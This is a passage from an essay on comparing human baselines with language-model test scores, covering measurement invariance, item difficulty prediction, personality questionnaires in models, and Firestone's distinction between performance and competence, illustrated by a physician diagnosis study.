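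*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews this research and finds that models often preserve much of the order of difficulty, although this varies by subject. They do much worse at estimating how hard each question is for people. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 on questions with difficulties between −2 and 2. Guessing 0 for every question would have given an error of about 1.15 if those difficulties were evenly spread. The review also cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions.

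Better models may not solve this problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked several models to predict how hard people would find questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the most advanced, tended to treat them as easy. This is another reason to be cautious about the world-population scale, which uses models to estimate how people would do.

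Even translating a question can break invariance among models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found differential item functioning (DIF), relative to the English versions, in 48.3% of questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. On the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points on average. In Swahili, 69% of MMLU questions showed DIF, so a model that matches a human baseline in English may fall well short of Swahili speakers who know the subject just as well as the English speakers.

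### Do models have something like general intelligence?

A single general factor explains roughly 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores on mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that models' scores on different tests were also positively related.

A follow-up, *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), used results from 591 models to shorten three benchmarks to about 60 questions each. The benchmarks test everyday inference (HellaSwag and Winogrande) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The short versions were very reliable (0.96 to 0.99), and their scores correlated at about 0.90 with full-version scores. The paper suggests that short tests would make direct comparisons with people possible.

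Short question sets would make it easier to compare people with models, because few people will answer thousands of questions. But the reliability figures describe how well the questions rank models. A set of questions could rank both models and people reliably while measuring different things in each. One model may outscore another because it is larger or has trained on more mathematics, while one person may outscore another because of better schooling or a better memory. To test whether the questions measure the same ability in both, researchers would need to give the same 60 questions to a large sample of people and compare how difficult each question is for people and for models.

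Tests of emotional intelligence leave the same gap in the evidence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. The scores show that the models can identify the answers the tests count as correct. People who know how to respond to an upset colleague can probably also notice when a colleague is upset, but the written tests give no evidence that this is true of models.

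### What happened with personality questionnaires

Researchers have tested invariance more often with personality questionnaires than with ability tests. They use factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. For example, people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they enjoy meeting strangers, so questions about both relate to a factor called extraversion.

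The questionnaires do not seem to work this way for models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the links between questions and factors differed substantially from those in people. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found a mostly sensible structure in people's answers to one questionnaire but none in GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's. In the models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, where agreeing lowers the score. The models' answers were apparently grouped by the questions' wording rather than their content.

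A test can have high reliability and still fail in this way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Some of the scales scored well on a common measure of reliability, but the pattern of answers did not fit the structure found in human answers at all.

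Models may differ from one another in ways that don't match standard human traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires and found that one factor explained 47.1% of the differences between the models. This factor mainly reflected how far a model claimed to have experiences of its own and how rarely it gave socially desirable answers.

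These results show that a test that has worked well with people may not work with models. They do not show that ability tests fail in the same way, because a personality questionnaire has no correct answers, whereas a model's solution to an equation can be marked correct however the model reached it.

### Differences in memory, stamina, senses and time

People and models differ in several ways that can make a question easier for one group even when both are equal in the ability it is meant to measure.

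Questions that require broad recall favour models. A question that combines virology with patent law is hard for people mainly because few have studied both. GPQA's baseline reduces this advantage by having specialists answer questions only in their own science.

Fatigue and time limits affect people more towards the end of a test. If people run out of time, the last questions will seem difficult even if they are easy, and putting them first would change the baseline. A model that answers each question in a new session isn't affected by fatigue and usually works much faster, but it can have other limits, such as a cap on how much text it can produce or process at once.

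Tools can favour either people or models. A calculator helps people most on questions where the arithmetic is the hard part, but a model that can run code may gain more on long calculations. The same tool does not always help both equally, especially if it has a screen designed for people.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes too far in arguing that some of these differences make direct comparison meaningless. A difference matters only if it changes the scores, which researchers can check by varying one condition at a time. The paper also claims that models have perfect recall of everything in their current session, but in the *n*-back study Llama 3.1 70B named only 93% of letters correctly at 3-back. Its point about scoring is more useful. Models tend to give long explanations, and a scoring system that expects a single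 word may mark a correct explanation as wrong.

### The physicians who couldn't look anything up

Microsoft's diagnosis study shows how one test condition can affect people and models differently. Physicians averaged 19.9% when the researchers banned outside resources, and 36.1% in the later version, which allowed them. The ban kept physicians from looking things up, but a language model can still use the large amount of medical literature it learned in training.

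Suppose that a correct diagnosis requires two steps: reasoning towards the right kind of disease, and then recalling the particular rare disease that fits. These invented success rates would roughly reproduce the published scores:

| | Reasoning | Recall | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Physicians with references | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| AI system | 85% | 98% | 83% |

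In this example, the system diagnoses correctly about four times as often as physicians without references, but its lead in reasoning is less than twofold. Other combinations of the two abilities would fit the scores equally well, and some of the physicians' improvement may have come from testing different people. The example shows only that a single score cannot separate the two abilities. To separate them, researchers could give the same physicians some cases with references and some without, and record whether the physicians suspected the right kind of disease before looking anything up.

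The researchers could instead have hidden the published answers by blocking only the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases and anything that discusses them, which would have been harder to enforce but fairer. Nori and colleagues say their results do not yet establish that the system works in real clinical decisions.

### Performance and competence

A low score can come from a lack of ability or from something that stops the test-taker from showing it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often confuse these two causes when they compare people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is how it behaves on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know the grammar of their own language still stumble over long, tangled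 sentences, which exceed their memory.

Developmental psychologists use the distinction between knowledge and performance when they test infants. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this could be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. Psychologists therefore looked for a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. They found that infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests the infants knew that unsupported objects should fall.

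A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone uses research on image recognition to propose three guidelines for comparing people and machines. The first is to give machines human-like limits. People see sharply only at the centre of their vision, so a researcher could blur the edges of the images a model receives. The second is to give people machine-like limits, such as making them choose from the same fixed list of labels. The third is to adapt the task for people and machines so that it tests the same ability in both, as psychologists did for infants and as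 Lampinen did when he gave Chinchilla examples of nested sentences.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Measuring a human baseline is a good way to correct this, because it replaces assumptions about what people can do with their actual results. In the diagnosis study, for instance, even the best of the unaided physicians missed more than half of the cases.

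Someone could misuse Firestone's argument to excuse any failure. A model's defenders can blame its image processing when it fails at visual tasks and its harness when it fails at long ones. The case of Nim suggests that such disputes can be settled if whoever proposes an obstacle also says how to remove it. If removing it makes no difference, the obstacle doesn't explain the failure. But people may still disagree about which obstacles are external to an ability. Most would agree that eyesight isn't part of mathematical skill, but a good memory for rare diseases is arguably part of diagnostic skill.

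### When only performance matters

For some decisions, the reason a model fails does not matter. If a model cannot process an insurance claim because it misreads the form, an insurer cannot use it for that job, even if it understands insurance. Firestone separates the question of whether machines think like people from the engineering goal of building machines that work. METR describes a time horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace at a given success rate, and this description does not depend on how the model does the work.

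This reply is right about many practical decisions, but it makes the test conditions more important. The insurer needs to know how the model does on the company's own forms and software, and how its staff do with their usual tools. Similarly, a comparison with doctors who are not allowed to use reference books is a poor guide for a hospital where they are.

Whether people and models find the same tasks difficult also matters to someone who cares only about performance, unless the test contains exactly the tasks the model will be given. In the two-type example, an employer might see equal scores of 60% and expect the model to match a typical employee. If 80% of the firm's work is type A, the model will get 48% of all the work right and the employee 72%. The employer can avoid this mistake by looking at the results for each type of task, without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

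Competence matters more when conditions may change. A company choosing software to use this month can ignore what a model might do with better tools, but a safety evaluator can't, because someone else may supply those tools. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated what the same model could do with a different harness and no further training.
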